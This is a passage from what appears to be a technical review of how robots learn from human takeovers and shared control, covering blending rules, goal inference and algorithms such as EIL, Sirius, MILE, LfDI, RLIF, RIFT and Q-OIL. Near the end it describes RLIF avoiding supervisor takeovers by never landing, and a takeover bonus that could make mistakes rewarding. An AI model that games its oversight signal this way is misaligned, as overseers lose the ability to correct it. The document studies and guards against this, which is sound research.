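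On a real robot, the clearest difference was in unscrewing a cap. The policy with the trigger succeeded in 14 of 21 trials (67%) and the one without it in 8 (38%). Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight, but the failures suggest a real cause. A cap that has turned once looks the same as a closed one, so the policy without the trigger often tried to lift it too early. The routine always turned it the same number of times. In two other tasks, the policies with and without a trigger differed by only one or two successes.

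Van Haastregt and colleagues point out that an operator could also trigger these motions during a takeover, but they tested only full demonstrations and didn't measure the operators' workload. In a takeover that lasts a few seconds, choosing the right motion from a menu may take longer than making the awkward movement by hand.

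## Separating the person's command from the machine's in shared control

An axis lock gives some directions of movement to the machine and leaves the rest to the operator. In shared control, which many papers call shared autonomy, the person and the machine steer the same movement at the same time, and the robot executes a combination of their commands. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, reviewed 195 papers on such systems from 2020 to 2024. They counted 32 that blended the two inputs directly, and only optimisation methods were more common. The basic blending rule is a weighted average:

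u = (1 − α) · u_person + α · u_machine

Here u is the command the robot executes, and α is the machine's share of control, from 0 (the person steers alone) to 1 (the machine steers alone). A takeover is the extreme case, in which α drops from 1 to 0 and later returns to 1.

### One movement, two possible labels

Suppose +1 means full speed to the right. The person commands +1, the machine proposes −0.5 and α is 0.6. The robot executes

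0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = +0.1

A learner that stores the executed command infers that the robot should move slowly to the right, which neither the person nor the machine proposed. If +0.1 becomes the machine's next proposal and the person commands +1 again, the robot executes +0.46, and in the round after that +0.68. Each round removes 40% of the remaining error, so the proposal takes six rounds to come within 0.1 of the person's command, compared with one round if the learner stores the person's command instead.

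The average can also be worse than either command. If the person steers left around a post and the machine steers right, the robot may drive straight into it. In *A Model Predictive Control Approach To Blending In Shared Control*, Jabbour, Vulliez and colleagues (2026) make the general point that linear blending doesn't guarantee a feasible motion.

Storing the person's command seems safer, but it assumes that the person would have given the same command without the machine. Someone who notices the robot resisting may push harder. To make the robot move at speed v, a person who understands the assistance has to command

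u_person = (v − α · u_machine) / (1 − α)

The table shows what that means for a person who always wants +0.4.

| Machine's share, α | Command needed if the machine proposes −0.5 | Command needed if the machine proposes +0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| 0.3 | +0.79 | +0.36 |
| 0.6 | +1.75, beyond the joystick's limit of +1 | +0.25 |

The +1 in the first example could therefore come from someone who wants full speed and ignores the assistance, in which case the person's command is the right label. It could also come from someone who wants +0.1 and is compensating exactly for the assistance, so the executed command is the right label. Or the person may want +0.4 but can't push the joystick any further, in which case both labels are wrong.

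### Inferring the goal from the person's input

To propose a useful command, the machine needs an estimate of what the person is trying to do. In *Assitive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (2012), Dragan and Srinivasa had eight students steer a robot's arm by moving their own. The students had to grasp the farther of two objects. The robot predicted an object and blended in its own motion towards it, by an amount that depended on its confidence:

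c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

where d is the distance still to go to the predicted object and D is the distance at which confidence reaches zero. In a timid mode, α rose with c up to a ceiling, so the student always kept some control. In an aggressive mode, the machine took over completely once c passed a minimum.

Tasks took about 28 s on average, and those with a wrong prediction took 30.1 s longer than those with a correct one. When the task was hard and the prediction correct, every student was faster with aggressive help and preferred it. When the prediction was wrong, they were faster with timid help and clearly preferred that. Opinions split on easy tasks with a correct prediction, where some students chose the slightly slower timid mode because they felt more in control. Students also said that after seeing the robot make a wrong prediction, they no longer trusted the aggressive mode and couldn't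 tell from its motion whether its prediction was correct.

If d is the robot's own distance from the object, this kind of confidence can grow without new evidence from the person. The assistance moves the arm closer, which raises c and brings more assistance. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) lists a related loop, between the prediction and the person's behaviour, among the challenges for such systems.

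Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, keep the robot's motion out of the evidence. Their method works as follows:

1. For each possible goal g, a model gives the probability of every input the person might make. An input becomes exponentially less likely as it makes reaching g more costly.
2. The machine multiplies these probabilities over the person's inputs so far and applies Bayes' rule: P(g | inputs) ∝ P(g) · Π P(u_t | x_t, g), where u_t is the input at time t and x_t is the robot's position.
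3. For each action it could take, the machine estimates the remaining cost of reaching each goal, and averages those costs using the probabilities from step 2.
4. It moves in the direction that lowers the average, with a penalty for departing from the person's command.

The calculation in step 3 assumes that the true goal will become known right after the next action, hence the name "hindsight optimisation". This assumption lets the robot help before the goal is certain. If a cup and a canteen are both ahead, moving forward is useful whichever one the person wants.

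When a robot infers what a person wants, it should count only the person's inputs as evidence. Suppose someone who wants the left-hand cup is twice as likely to push the joystick left as someone who wants the right-hand cup, and the robot initially considers both cups equally likely. One leftward input raises the probability that the person wants the left cup to 67%, and three raise it to 89%. If the robot also counted its own leftward steps as inputs, two steps could raise the probability from 67% to 89% after the person had let go of the joystick.

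Javdani and colleagues had ten people with experience in robotics use two joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup, both with hindsight optimisation and with the older method of predicting a single goal and blending. Participants were significantly faster with hindsight optimisation and gave less input, and their survey answers show they noticed the gain in speed. But their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 for blending to 7 for hindsight optimisation, though with ten people the difference from a neutral 4 wasn't statistically significant. They felt more in control with blending, and one complained that the faster system seemed to have a mind of its own.

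*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) cites studies in which people preferred the challenge of steering for themselves to losing their sense of control. It also describes a system that lets users set the level of assistance directly. Logs from such a system should include this setting, because a user who lowers it mid-task is also correcting the machine.

### How people change their input when the machine helps

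Javdani and colleagues' recordings show people responding to the same assistance in opposite ways. Some who liked hindsight optimisation let the robot do most of the work and gave just enough input to steer it to the right object. One of them never gave input along one of the three axes, because the assistance always moved the robot along that axis by itself. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the same assistance.

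If a user relaxes and lets the assistance control one axis, a learner that stores only the person's commands would learn a command of zero along that axis. A robot that followed the learned policy without assistance would then never reach the objects. The executed command is the better label for this user, but for someone correcting a wrong prediction, it would include the error they were trying to correct.

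Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, measured how input changes with α. Twenty-four people used the arrow keys to steer a spiked ball into moving bubbles, for one minute at each of three levels of assistance. The ball could cross the window in less than a second, so precise steering was hard. At α = 1, the keys affected only the machine's estimate of which bubble the person wanted. The researchers sorted people's descriptions of their strategies into themes, and the table shows how many of the 24 people mentioned each of five themes.

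| Strategy | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific tactics, such as moving along diagonals | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Steering in a general direction | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Following the robot's lead | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Pressing keys at random | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Giving as little input as possible | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The recorded key presses are consistent with these descriptions. People changed direction less as α rose, and the differences between all three levels were significant. They also spent less of the minute pressing keys at α = 1 than at the other two levels. Scores rose with every increase in assistance, so people gave the least informative input when their scores were highest. A learner trained on their key presses at α = 1 would learn partly from random presses, and one trained on the ball's movements would copy the machine.

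These measurements have a weakness, because assistance also changes where the ball goes. People may have turned less often at α = 0.5 partly because they met fewer situations that called for a turn. Showing that the same situation produces different input would require comparing moments when the ball and the bubbles were in similar positions. Still, people probably did change their behaviour, since several said they had started leaving precise aiming to the machine.

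In a second experiment, the assistance was deliberately wrong. Thirty passers-by steered a robot arm over one of two cups of sweets while the machine pulled it towards three points where there were no cups. At α = 0.5, they succeeded in 42 of 120 attempts (35%). Aronson and Short then adjusted the difficulty to each person's results:

| Second round | People | Speed | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
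| α = 0.2 | 16 who had succeeded at most once | Halved | 61 of 64 (95%) |
| α = 0.5 | 9 who had succeeded twice | Unchanged | 16 of 36 (44%) |
| α = 0.8 | 5 who had succeeded three or four times | Up by half | 10 of 20 (50%) |

Aronson and Short argue that people could succeed only by adapting to the assistance. This claim is too strong for the lower levels, since anyone who keeps steering towards the cup will push back when the arm drifts, even without knowing why it drifts. People did improve with practice, by an average of 0.3 successes between the earlier and later attempts, but they had no trial runs beforehand and may simply have been getting used to the robot.

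The successes at α = 0.8 are harder to explain as participants pushing back against the machine, because a full push on the stick had only a quarter of the machine's weight and couldn't have held the arm against a full-strength pull. These five people probably used the machine's predictions instead. A person can make the assistance carry the arm over the cup by steering towards one false goal and then another. Some participants described finding positions where the arm stayed steady, which the researchers had not designed. In a log of such an attempt, "left" may mean that the person wanted the machine to predict the left-hand goal, even if the cup was on the right.

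How people adapt also seems to depend on whether they can tell what the machine is doing. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), a study of two-handed teleoperation, warns that people who don't notice a shift in control may tense opposing muscles at once until they adapt. In one of its tasks, assistance that responded to the operator's state caused fewer negative feelings than fixed assistance, but people were slightly less satisfied with it overall. The researchers attribute this to unpredictable behaviour while the system was still adjusting to each person.

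One remedy is to estimate how the person is adapting. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) uses level-k models from game theory. A level-0 person ignores what the other party does, a level-1 person responds to a level-0 partner, and so on. The system estimates which model fits the person while they steer and chooses its assistance to match. The same estimate could help a learner choose between labels, because commands from someone who ignores the machine need no adjustment.

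Separating the person's command from the machine's would work only if the log contains the person's command, the machine's proposal and α at every step. An executed command of +0.1, for example, could result from infinitely many combinations of the three, so nobody can recover the person's command from it alone. Short stretches at α = 0 in similar situations would also help, since they show what the person does unaided.

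### Commands the person didn't mean to give

So far the person's command has been deliberate, even when it compensated for the machine. With a difficult device, the recorded command may be a slip. Gopinath and colleagues, who tested how often a sip-and-puff straw registers the wrong breath, use those measurements to work backwards through three stages:

- the intended action, a, such as moving the robot forward
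- the intended command, φ_i, which is the breath that the person believes will do it, such as a soft puff
- the measured command, φ_m, which is the breath that the device registers, such as a hard puff

A person can go wrong at the first step by misremembering the mapping, or at the second by blowing too hard. Adding up over all the commands the person might have intended gives

P(a | φ_m) ∝ P(a) · Σ P(φ_m | φ_i) · P(φ_i | a)

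where P(a) is how likely the action was before the device registered anything. The system takes the most probable action and works out which command would produce it. If that differs from the measured command and the system is sufficiently certain, it steps in. A filtering version blocks the measured command, and a corrective version replaces it with the inferred one. Otherwise the person's command passes through unchanged.

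The ten participants steered a simulated robot along set paths. They could move it in only one of three dimensions at a time and used the straw to switch between dimensions. Each path required five switches, and each attempt was limited to 50 s. Each participant made 12 attempts with each kind of help and 12 with none.

With corrective help, people finished fastest, succeeded more often and reported a lower workload, and most preferred it. Filtering was slower than no help. When people gave a wrong command, filtering meant that nothing happened and they had to work out the right one, whereas without help they could reach the right setting by quickly switching several times. In successful attempts, people with either kind of help made only the five switches needed, while unaided people made up to three times as many.

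Corrective help would give a learner intended commands in place of many accidental ones. But the system in this study had the right path, so P(a) favoured the right action. In a real-time correction, the machine's only estimate of the right action may come from the policy that the person is trying to correct.

Suppose the device confuses soft and hard puffs 10% of the time, and a person uses a hard puff to make the robot do something that the policy considers only 2% likely. The probability that the person meant it is

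0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 16%

The system would treat the hard puff as a probable slip and replace it with the command the policy predicted. The more confident a wrong policy is, the more corrections this would erase. The log should therefore keep the measured command next to the inferred one, and P(a) should come from a source other than the policy being corrected.

### Handing over control without a jolt

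A complete handover seems to avoid mixed commands, because the person then steers alone, but the switch itself can change the commands suddenly. Kobayashi (2025), in *CubeDAgger*, studies robots that can lose their balance or hit something when this happens. He starts from EnsembleDAgger, in which the person gives commands all the time and the robot chooses at each step whether to execute the person's command or the policy's. The robot follows the policy when the policy's copies agree with one another and their average is within a set distance of the person's command. Otherwise it follows the person.

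When that distance is set to 1, as in Kobayashi's test, a mild correction has no effect. Suppose the policy commands −0.5, its copies agree, and the person wants +0.3. The difference is only 0.8, so the policy stays in control. The person has to exceed +0.5 to take over. If they try +0.6, the robot's command jumps from −0.5 to +0.6 in one step, and the log records +0.6 as the expert's action, twice what the person wanted. At 30 commands per second, a person who takes 0.4 s to ease off adds 12 such entries to the log.

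A person used a SpaceMouse to steer the body of a real four-legged robot, which had to scoop up three balls with a net. With EnsembleDAgger, the policy kept control early on and made wrong movements. The person exaggerated their commands to get control back, and the sudden switches led to collisions with the walls before the person could react.

CubeDAgger replaces the switch with a compromise. The robot executes the command c that minimises

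Σ w_k · |a_k − c|^p

where the a_k are the commands of the policy's ten copies and the person, and the w_k are their weights. With p = 2, the result is a weighted mean, which is the blending rule with α equal to the copies' combined weight. The method adjusts p to the way the commands are spread. As p approaches 1 the compromise becomes the median, which disregards outliers, and for a very large p it lies halfway between the two extremes. The person's weight grows as their command moves away from those of the copies, so control shifts towards them by degrees.

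Kobayashi also adds a training term that keeps the copies' commands within a tolerance of the person's without letting them become identical. The method adds slowly varying noise to the policy's commands, so that the robot encounters a wider range of situations without shaking.

In three simulated tasks with programs as experts, EnsembleDAgger performed badly during data collection with the loose limit of 1. With a limit of 0.1 it performed well, but the policies it trained handled disturbances poorly. CubeDAgger's policies handled disturbances best, and its performance during data collection fell less than EnsembleDAgger's did with the loose limit.

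On the real robot, CubeDAgger completed three 30-minute runs, in which the person missed only two balls. The trained policies then scooped all three balls in 8 of 15 tests. Policies from EnsembleDAgger, and from a version of CubeDAgger with rapidly changing noise, never scooped all three. The rapid noise also shook the camera picture enough to give the person motion sickness. Each alternative was run only once because the work was too tiring to repeat, and the paper describes only one human expert. The collisions show that an abrupt switch can be dangerous, but not how often they would happen with other operators.

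Gradual transfer has a mixed effect on the labels. CubeDAgger stores the person's command and never the compromise, so it avoids the +0.1 error. It also removes the reason to exaggerate to trigger a switch. But the person still has a reason to push harder whenever the compromise falls short of what they want, and the right amount of extra push changes from step to step as the weights change. Kobayashi concedes that people steering such robots can't always choose the best action, which makes the data noisy.

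After an abrupt switch to human control, the person's first commands may be poor, but once they have settled, the robot does what they tell it and the label is clear. Gradual transfer may never provide a period when the label is clear. It also has no definite moment of takeover, so a learner can't use the timing to infer the goal or the person's tolerance for error.

A robot arm that can hold still for a moment doesn't need to mix the operator's commands with the machine's permanently. Zhu, Yao and colleagues blend the two for a fixed 2 s and then give the operator full control, which avoids the jolt and limits the unclear labels to a known period that a learner can leave out. A four-legged robot in motion may fall before the operator settles in, so the less certain labels from gradual transfer may be the only ones that are safe to collect.

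## What learning algorithms assume about delayed and imperfect corrections

The operator starts moving the drifting gripper back at 12 cm/s when it is 6 cm off its line. From the log, the simplest learner infers that the gripper should move back at 12 cm/s whenever it is 6 cm off, and that whatever the robot did earlier was acceptable. Both inferences depend on assumptions that engineers seldom write down.

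### The argument for copying a takeover

The simplest learner's five assumptions serve as the premises of the argument:

- Promptness: the operator takes over as soon as the robot's behaviour stops being acceptable.
- Completeness: the operator does so every time.
- Skill: the operator's actions are right for the situation.
- Fidelity: the log pairs the action the operator intended with the situation they were responding to.
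- Consistency: the operator's standards and skill stay the same throughout.

If the operator corrects every error promptly, the learner can treat everything the operator left alone as acceptable. If the operator is skilled and the system records their actions accurately, each recorded action is the right label for the situation stored with it. If the operator is also consistent, the learner can pool labels from different hours and days.

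HG-DAgger doesn't need the first two premises, because it copies only the human's actions and infers nothing when the human doesn't intervene. A late takeover doesn't make its labels false, but it leaves the data without labels for smaller errors. Spencer and colleagues prove that this gap can make a learner that uses only the human's actions arbitrarily bad at avoiding situations that require recovery, even if it imitates the recoveries almost as well as possible.

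### Early methods for the moments before a takeover

Their own 2020 method, expert intervention learning (EIL), was an early attempt to fill the gap. EIL labels the last stretch before a takeover "bad", so it doesn't need people to take over as promptly. But it labels everything earlier "good", which assumes that people take over whenever the machine behaves badly. HG-DAgger doesn't need that assumption.

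EIL learns a cost Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, and the robot always chooses the action with the lowest cost. The log supplies three kinds of constraint:

| Part of the log | Constraint | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's actions that the person left alone | Q(s, a) ≤ B | max(0, Q(s, a) − B) |
| Robot's last actions before a takeover | Q(s, a) > B | max(0, B − Q(s, a)) |
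| Person's actions | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ | Sum of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) |

B is a fixed boundary between acceptable and unacceptable, which the researchers set to 0. The method can also mark the person's first few actions as bad, because the person may have taken over in a situation that the robot should never have reached.

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car taking a sharp corner. They marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad, choosing that number based on how far ahead the car planned, which they considered more important than the driver's reaction time. HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions after 560 steps of driving, 223 of them driven by the human, while EIL needed 1,120 steps, 311 of them driven by the human. But EIL's final policy steered much more smoothly, with a jerkiness score of 0.0135, compared with 0.0217 for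 HG-DAgger and 0.0114 for the human. HG-DAgger had learned mostly from abrupt recoveries and kept weaving.

The researchers had told the driver to intervene as consistently as possible, which helps make the algorithm's assumptions true. One reviewer, whose comments were published with Spencer and colleagues' paper, doubted that people would take over "as soon as" the robot erred, because people are inconsistent and their standards shift. Another asked what would happen if part of the window had the wrong label. Spencer and colleagues replied that a badly chosen window gradually makes EIL behave like HG-DAgger. Later evidence, described below, suggests that the effect can be considerably worse than that.

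*Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning* (Bi, Dhiman and colleagues, 2020) explicitly drops the assumption that experts intervene promptly. Its method interpolates the expert's interventions back in time, a step called backtracking, so that the moments before a takeover also get corrected actions. It also splits the policy into one level that chooses a sub-goal for the near future and another that chooses actions to reach it. A timing error affects a sub-goal some way ahead less than it affects an action at one exact moment.

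The drawback is that the learner now trains on actions nobody took. Bi and colleagues report faster training and better final performance than with ordinary learning from demonstrations. The two methods differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't measure how much backtracking contributed.

Sirius takes a more cautious approach. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, sort the data into four classes and give every example in class c the weight

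w(c) = P*(c) / P(c)

where P(c) is the class's share of the data and P*(c) is the share that the researchers want it to have in training. The table shows the weights for a made-up data set.

| Class | Share of the data | Share wanted | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full human demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Human actions in takeovers | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Robot's actions just before a takeover | 10% | 0% | 0 |
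| Robot's other actions | 60% | 30% | 0.5 |

The policy then copies all the examples in proportion to their weights. Sirius therefore allows for a short delay before each takeover instead of assuming promptness, but it still assumes completeness for the rest of the robot's actions. Completeness is more plausible here than in most studies because the operator had to make sure that every run succeeded. The operator could still let clumsy motion pass, though, and the policy would copy it.

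Liu and colleagues gave zero weight to the 15 actions before each takeover because their operator took about 2 s to react on average. Only one person supervised each task, so the reaction time and the results may not apply to other operators. In two simulated tasks, the policy got worse when the researchers removed either the zero weight or the extra weight they gave to takeovers. It did best when takeovers made up half of the training mix. Because of the zero weight, the policy can't learn what to do or what to avoid from the 2 s before a takeover.

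### Modelling the decision to take over

Instead of a fixed window, a learner can use a model of the person. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model both when people take over and what they do next. The model starts with the action the person would choose if they were in control:

P(a | s) = e^(Q(s, a)) / Σ e^(Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s, so higher is now better, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. This is the Boltzmann model, a standard description of a person who usually chooses well but sometimes slips. Many versions multiply Q by a factor β that sets how reliable the person is. For three actions with values 2, 1 and 0, a β of 1 gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. A β of 3 raises the probability of the best action to 95%, and a β of 0 makes all three equally likely.

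The person then compares their own action with what they expect the robot to do:

P(takeover | a, s) = Φ(Q(s, a) − expected Q of the robot's action − c)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and c is the effort of taking over. With c at 1, a person takes over 69% of the time when their action is 1.5 better than the one they expect from the robot, and 31% of the time when it is 0.5 better. People have to decide before they see the robot's next action, so they predict it from their mental model of the robot.

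MILE trains two neural networks together, one for the policy and one for the mental model, to predict both the takeovers and the human actions in the log. It doesn't require Q, because under the Boltzmann model the difference in Q between two actions equals the difference between their log probabilities.

This drops completeness, because the person intervenes only with some probability, and weakens skill, because the person may make mistakes. It keeps promptness, because the probability of a takeover depends only on the present situation. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model leaves out people who wait to see whether the robot will recover. They also assume that the person's mental model is accurate. In the gripper example, the model could attribute a takeover at 6 cm only to the operator's effort or tolerance, because it has no term for a slow reaction.

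In simulation, MILE matched or beat every other method tested, including HG-DAgger and Sirius. But the simulated people decided when to take over using MILE's own model, which gave it an advantage, so the tests with real people are more informative. With a real robot arm fitting an octagonal block through a hole, MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three runs each, while the other methods hardly improved. In a study with ten people, it also predicted takeovers better than a plain neural network did, and better than always guessing that no takeover would happen.

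### When errors don't average out

The Boltzmann model treats each action as an independent random draw, so a slip now does not make the same slip more likely a moment later. It also treats a person's reliability as constant. Real errors often violate both assumptions.

Suppose an operator's joystick makes them bring the gripper back to a point that is, on average, 1 cm to the right of the line, with a random scatter of 1 cm. A learner that treats the whole error as random averages 100 corrections and concludes that the operator wants the gripper 1 cm to the right, give or take 0.1 cm. MILE has no protection against this error, because it measures an action's value by how likely the person is to take it. It can't distinguish an operator who always grasps from the right because the device makes that easier from one who prefers to grasp from the right.

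Silence raises a similar problem. In the example with c at 1, one silent step is about 2.2 times as likely when the operator's advantage is 0.5 as when it is 1.5. A model that treats ten silent steps as independent multiplies ten of these ratios together and gets odds of about 3,000 to 1 that the robot was doing reasonably well. But if the operator spent those ten steps looking at their phone, the silence is not evidence of how well the robot was doing.

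A constant β also fits poorly when skill depends on what the person is doing. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' data, corrections were further from the best action than full demonstrations were, so a β estimated from demonstrations would make the learner give corrections too much weight. Fatigue would lower β over a session.

Laidlaw and Dragan, whose 2022 paper on systematic errors Korkmaz and Bıyık cite, draw the person's whole policy once instead of making a fresh draw for each choice. If someone leans to the right once, the model then predicts that they will do it again. This handles habits better, but the learner still can't tell a habit from a preference in the log without other evidence, such as whether the task succeeded.

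### Learning from Delayed Interventions

In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues proposed Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), which drops promptness and part of consistency. Each takeover can have its own threshold, and the supervisor reports it in hindsight. The supervisor takes over at step t if

c*(s_(t−w), a_(t−w)) + … + c*(s_t, a_t) > α

where c* is the cost that the supervisor privately assigns to each of the robot's actions, w is the number of past steps they take into account, and α is their intervention threshold.

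"Delay" here means the amount of error that a supervisor lets build up, and the rule includes no reaction time. Suppose the error at each moment is the gripper's distance from its line. If the supervisor takes over at 6 cm when the gripper drifts at 5 cm/s, the threshold is 3.6 cm·s of accumulated error. At 10 cm/s, the same threshold leads to a takeover at 8.5 cm. An operator who objects at 2 cm and needs 0.8 s to act would also take over at 6 cm at the slower speed, but at 10 cm at the faster one.

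Supervisors can't be expected to state a threshold in such units, so they choose one of four levels:

| Level | Situation at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | The robot has made a minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown |
| 2 | It will crash within 10 steps without help, has slowed down a lot, or has missed a clear chance to finish |
| 3 | The run will end unless someone takes over immediately |
| 4 | The robot has already crashed, or the takeover came too late to save it |

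These levels describe how serious the situation was, not how quickly the supervisor reacted. A supervisor who reacts instantly when another car swerves in front would still report level 3.

The learner uses the levels as follows:

1. It pairs a stretch that ended in a takeover with one that didn't, and marks the interrupted one as costlier. As explained earlier, it skips pairs in which the interrupted stretch had the lower threshold.
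2. It trains a cost function c to agree with these comparisons. If the costs in two stretches add up to C₁ and C₂, the probability that the first is costlier is e^(C₁) / (e^(C₁) + e^(C₂)), the same form that Pref-GUIDE uses for ratings. Totals of 3 and 1 give 88%.
3. It adds random noise ε to the person's recorded actions and trains c to return the size of the noise. This keeps the costs realistic.
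4. It trains the policy π to minimise c(s, π(s))² + ‖π(s) − a*‖², where a* is the person's action. The second term applies only where the person was in control, while the first applies everywhere.

The first term in step 4 lets the policy learn from the stretch before a takeover, which HG-DAgger leaves out. There are no human actions to imitate in that stretch, but the policy still learns that some of its own actions there were bad.

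Zhu and colleagues had people supervise a simulated car in three settings. A run counted as terminated if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side. One comparison method learned from people directly judging which of two stretches of driving was better, and it received at least as many judgements as LfDI had takeovers.

| Method | Highway: distance | Highway: terminated | Roundabout: finished | Roundabout: terminated | Intersection: finished | Intersection: terminated |
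|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 928 | 34% | 72% | 24% | 51% | 40% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 61% | 36% | 52% | 45% |
| Human comparisons | 513 | 83% | 65% | 32% | 51% | 46% |
| EIL | 130 | 100% | 61% | 30% | 48% | 44% |

The advantage is large on the highway, moderate at the roundabout and small at the intersection. Zhu and colleagues collected over 2,200 takeovers on the highway, far more than elsewhere, which may partly explain the pattern. At the intersection, other cars often crashed and blocked the road, so no method could finish much more than half of the runs.

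EIL's highway result is the clearest evidence against a fixed window. EIL did poorly both when it treated everything outside a 5-step window as good and when it treated everything inside a 30-step window as bad. The researchers conclude that the 30 steps before a late takeover mix good and bad actions. Even the best version of EIL drove fast and crashed every time, which is worse than HG-DAgger and contradicts the claim that a bad window merely makes the two methods alike. At the roundabout, though, EIL terminated less often than HG-DAgger.

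Further tests on the highway show what LfDI depends on:

| Version of LfDI | Terminated |
|---|---|
| Five cost functions instead of one | 28% |
| Standard | 34% |
| Without extra runs that nobody supervised | 50% |
| With noisy threshold labels | 58% |
| Without the noise training in step 3 | 99% |

The noisy labels were the thresholds that the researchers had asked supervisors to aim for, rather than the ones supervisors reported afterwards. Using them reduced LfDI's lead over HG-DAgger by nearly half, so the reports contain real information, and a supervisor who remembers badly would weaken the method considerably. The unsupervised runs also helped LfDI, because every crash in them automatically gets level 4, which let it learn from failures that were not in HG-DAgger's training data. Even without those runs, LfDI did much better than HG-DAgger.

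The researchers also compared the methods on the simulated humanoid, where high-delay data had reduced HG-DAgger's reward by about a fifth. The expert was a program that gave equally good corrections at every level of delay, so clumsy corrections can't explain that loss. When all the methods learned from 150 high-delay takeovers, LfDI's reward was 3,863 and the human-comparison method's was 3,739. That lead is small, since each figure varied by over 300 between measurements.

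LfDI still assumes that people are skilled and that their actions match their intentions. It assigns a cost of zero to every human action, including any overshoot caused by a slow video link. It also requires one more human judgement per takeover, or about 2,200 on the highway.

### Punishing the robot for takeovers

An alternative is to ignore what the person does and learn only from the fact that they stepped in. RLIF, an earlier method, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from rewards. It gives the robot a reward of −1 when a person takes over and 0 otherwise. This method doesn't assume that the person is skilled at the controls, because they can object to what the robot is doing without that skill.

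A learner can avoid takeovers without learning to do the task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated lunar lander whose supervisor stops it if it descends too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid being stopped by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

Their own method, RIFT, starts with a policy π₀ that already knows something about the task, usually from copying demonstrations. It then maximises the discounted sum of

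−φ(s, a) − ω · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where φ is the probability of a takeover and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the old one. The weight ω is small, often 0.001. Among all the ways to avoid takeovers, RIFT therefore favours those closest to what the robot was already doing. A lander that was trying to land keeps trying, but more slowly.

Pronovost and colleagues then delayed every takeover by a fixed number of steps. The table shows the resulting success rates, apparently for the lunar lander task. The times in the second column are based on that simulator's usual rate of 50 steps per second.

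| Delay in steps | Delay in seconds | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 8 | 0.16 | 27% | 100% |
| 16 | 0.32 | 39% | 99% |
| 32 | 0.64 | 1% | 99% |
| 64 | 1.28 | 2% | 99% |

RLIF's figures for delays of up to 20 steps are uncertain by about 20 percentage points, so the differences between them mean little. Performance clearly collapses at a delay of 32 steps (0.64 s), which is an ordinary human reaction time. A delay this long separates the penalty from the mistake so far that RLIF can no longer learn what to avoid.

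The researchers also added false takeovers, where nothing was wrong, and suppressed some genuine ones.

| Probability | False takeovers: RLIF | False takeovers: RIFT | Missed takeovers: RLIF | Missed takeovers: RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 99% | 66% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 47% | 92% | 31% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 67% | 91% | 45% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 59% | 61% | 20% | 95% |

The probability of a false takeover applies to a whole run, so at 0.9 nine out of ten faultless runs end early, but the probability of a missed takeover applies separately at each step. If a lander stays at fault, a supervisor who misses 90% of the time at each step still stops it after nine extra steps on average. This is more like a supervisor who reacts slowly than one who looks away for the whole descent, so the test provides little evidence about long lapses of attention.

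RIFT's robustness comes from the starting policy. It assumes that this policy is already roughly right, rather than that human corrections are prompt and complete. When Pronovost and colleagues started RIFT with a policy that had learned only to avoid takeovers and succeeded nearly half the time, it made no meaningful improvement.

All the supervisors were programs that could only stop the robot. Training took 2.5 million steps. At 50 steps per second, a person would have to watch for about 14 hours without a break. Their attention and standards would change over that time, and the experiments don't test the effect of either change.

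### Corrections as hints

Q-OIL, a reinforcement learning algorithm that Teegavarapu and colleagues built after finding that people's corrections are often poor, does not assume that the person is skilled but still uses their actions. The robot gets a reward for completing the task and a small bonus for every step taken under human control. The bonus encourages the robot to try what the person did, and the task reward determines whether it keeps doing so.

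A bonus of this kind can easily backfire. Reinforcement learning estimates the value of an action by adding its immediate reward to the value of the situation that follows. If takeovers earn a bonus, a mistake that triggers one leads to a valuable situation, so the estimated value of the mistake rises.

Suppose the bonus is 0.1 per step, a takeover lasts 20 steps, and each step into the future counts 1% less than the one before. The bonuses are then worth 1.82 at the start of the takeover, so the mistake just before it earns the robot 1.80. If completing the task is worth 1, the robot earns more by making the mistake than by completing the task.

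Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two value estimates:

Q_task(s, a) ← r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

Q_opt(s, a) ← r + bonus + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

Here r is the task reward, s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, and γ is the discount, 0.99 in the example. The bonus is b during a takeover and 0 otherwise. The robot chooses actions using Q_opt. But both estimates take the value of the next step from Q_task, which contains no bonuses, so each bonus raises the value of only the step that received it. In the example, the human's steps gain 0.1 each and the mistake gains nothing. As the robot improves and takeovers become rarer, the bonuses make up less of the training data and have less influence. The policy also copies human actions directly, but with a low weight of about 0.1.

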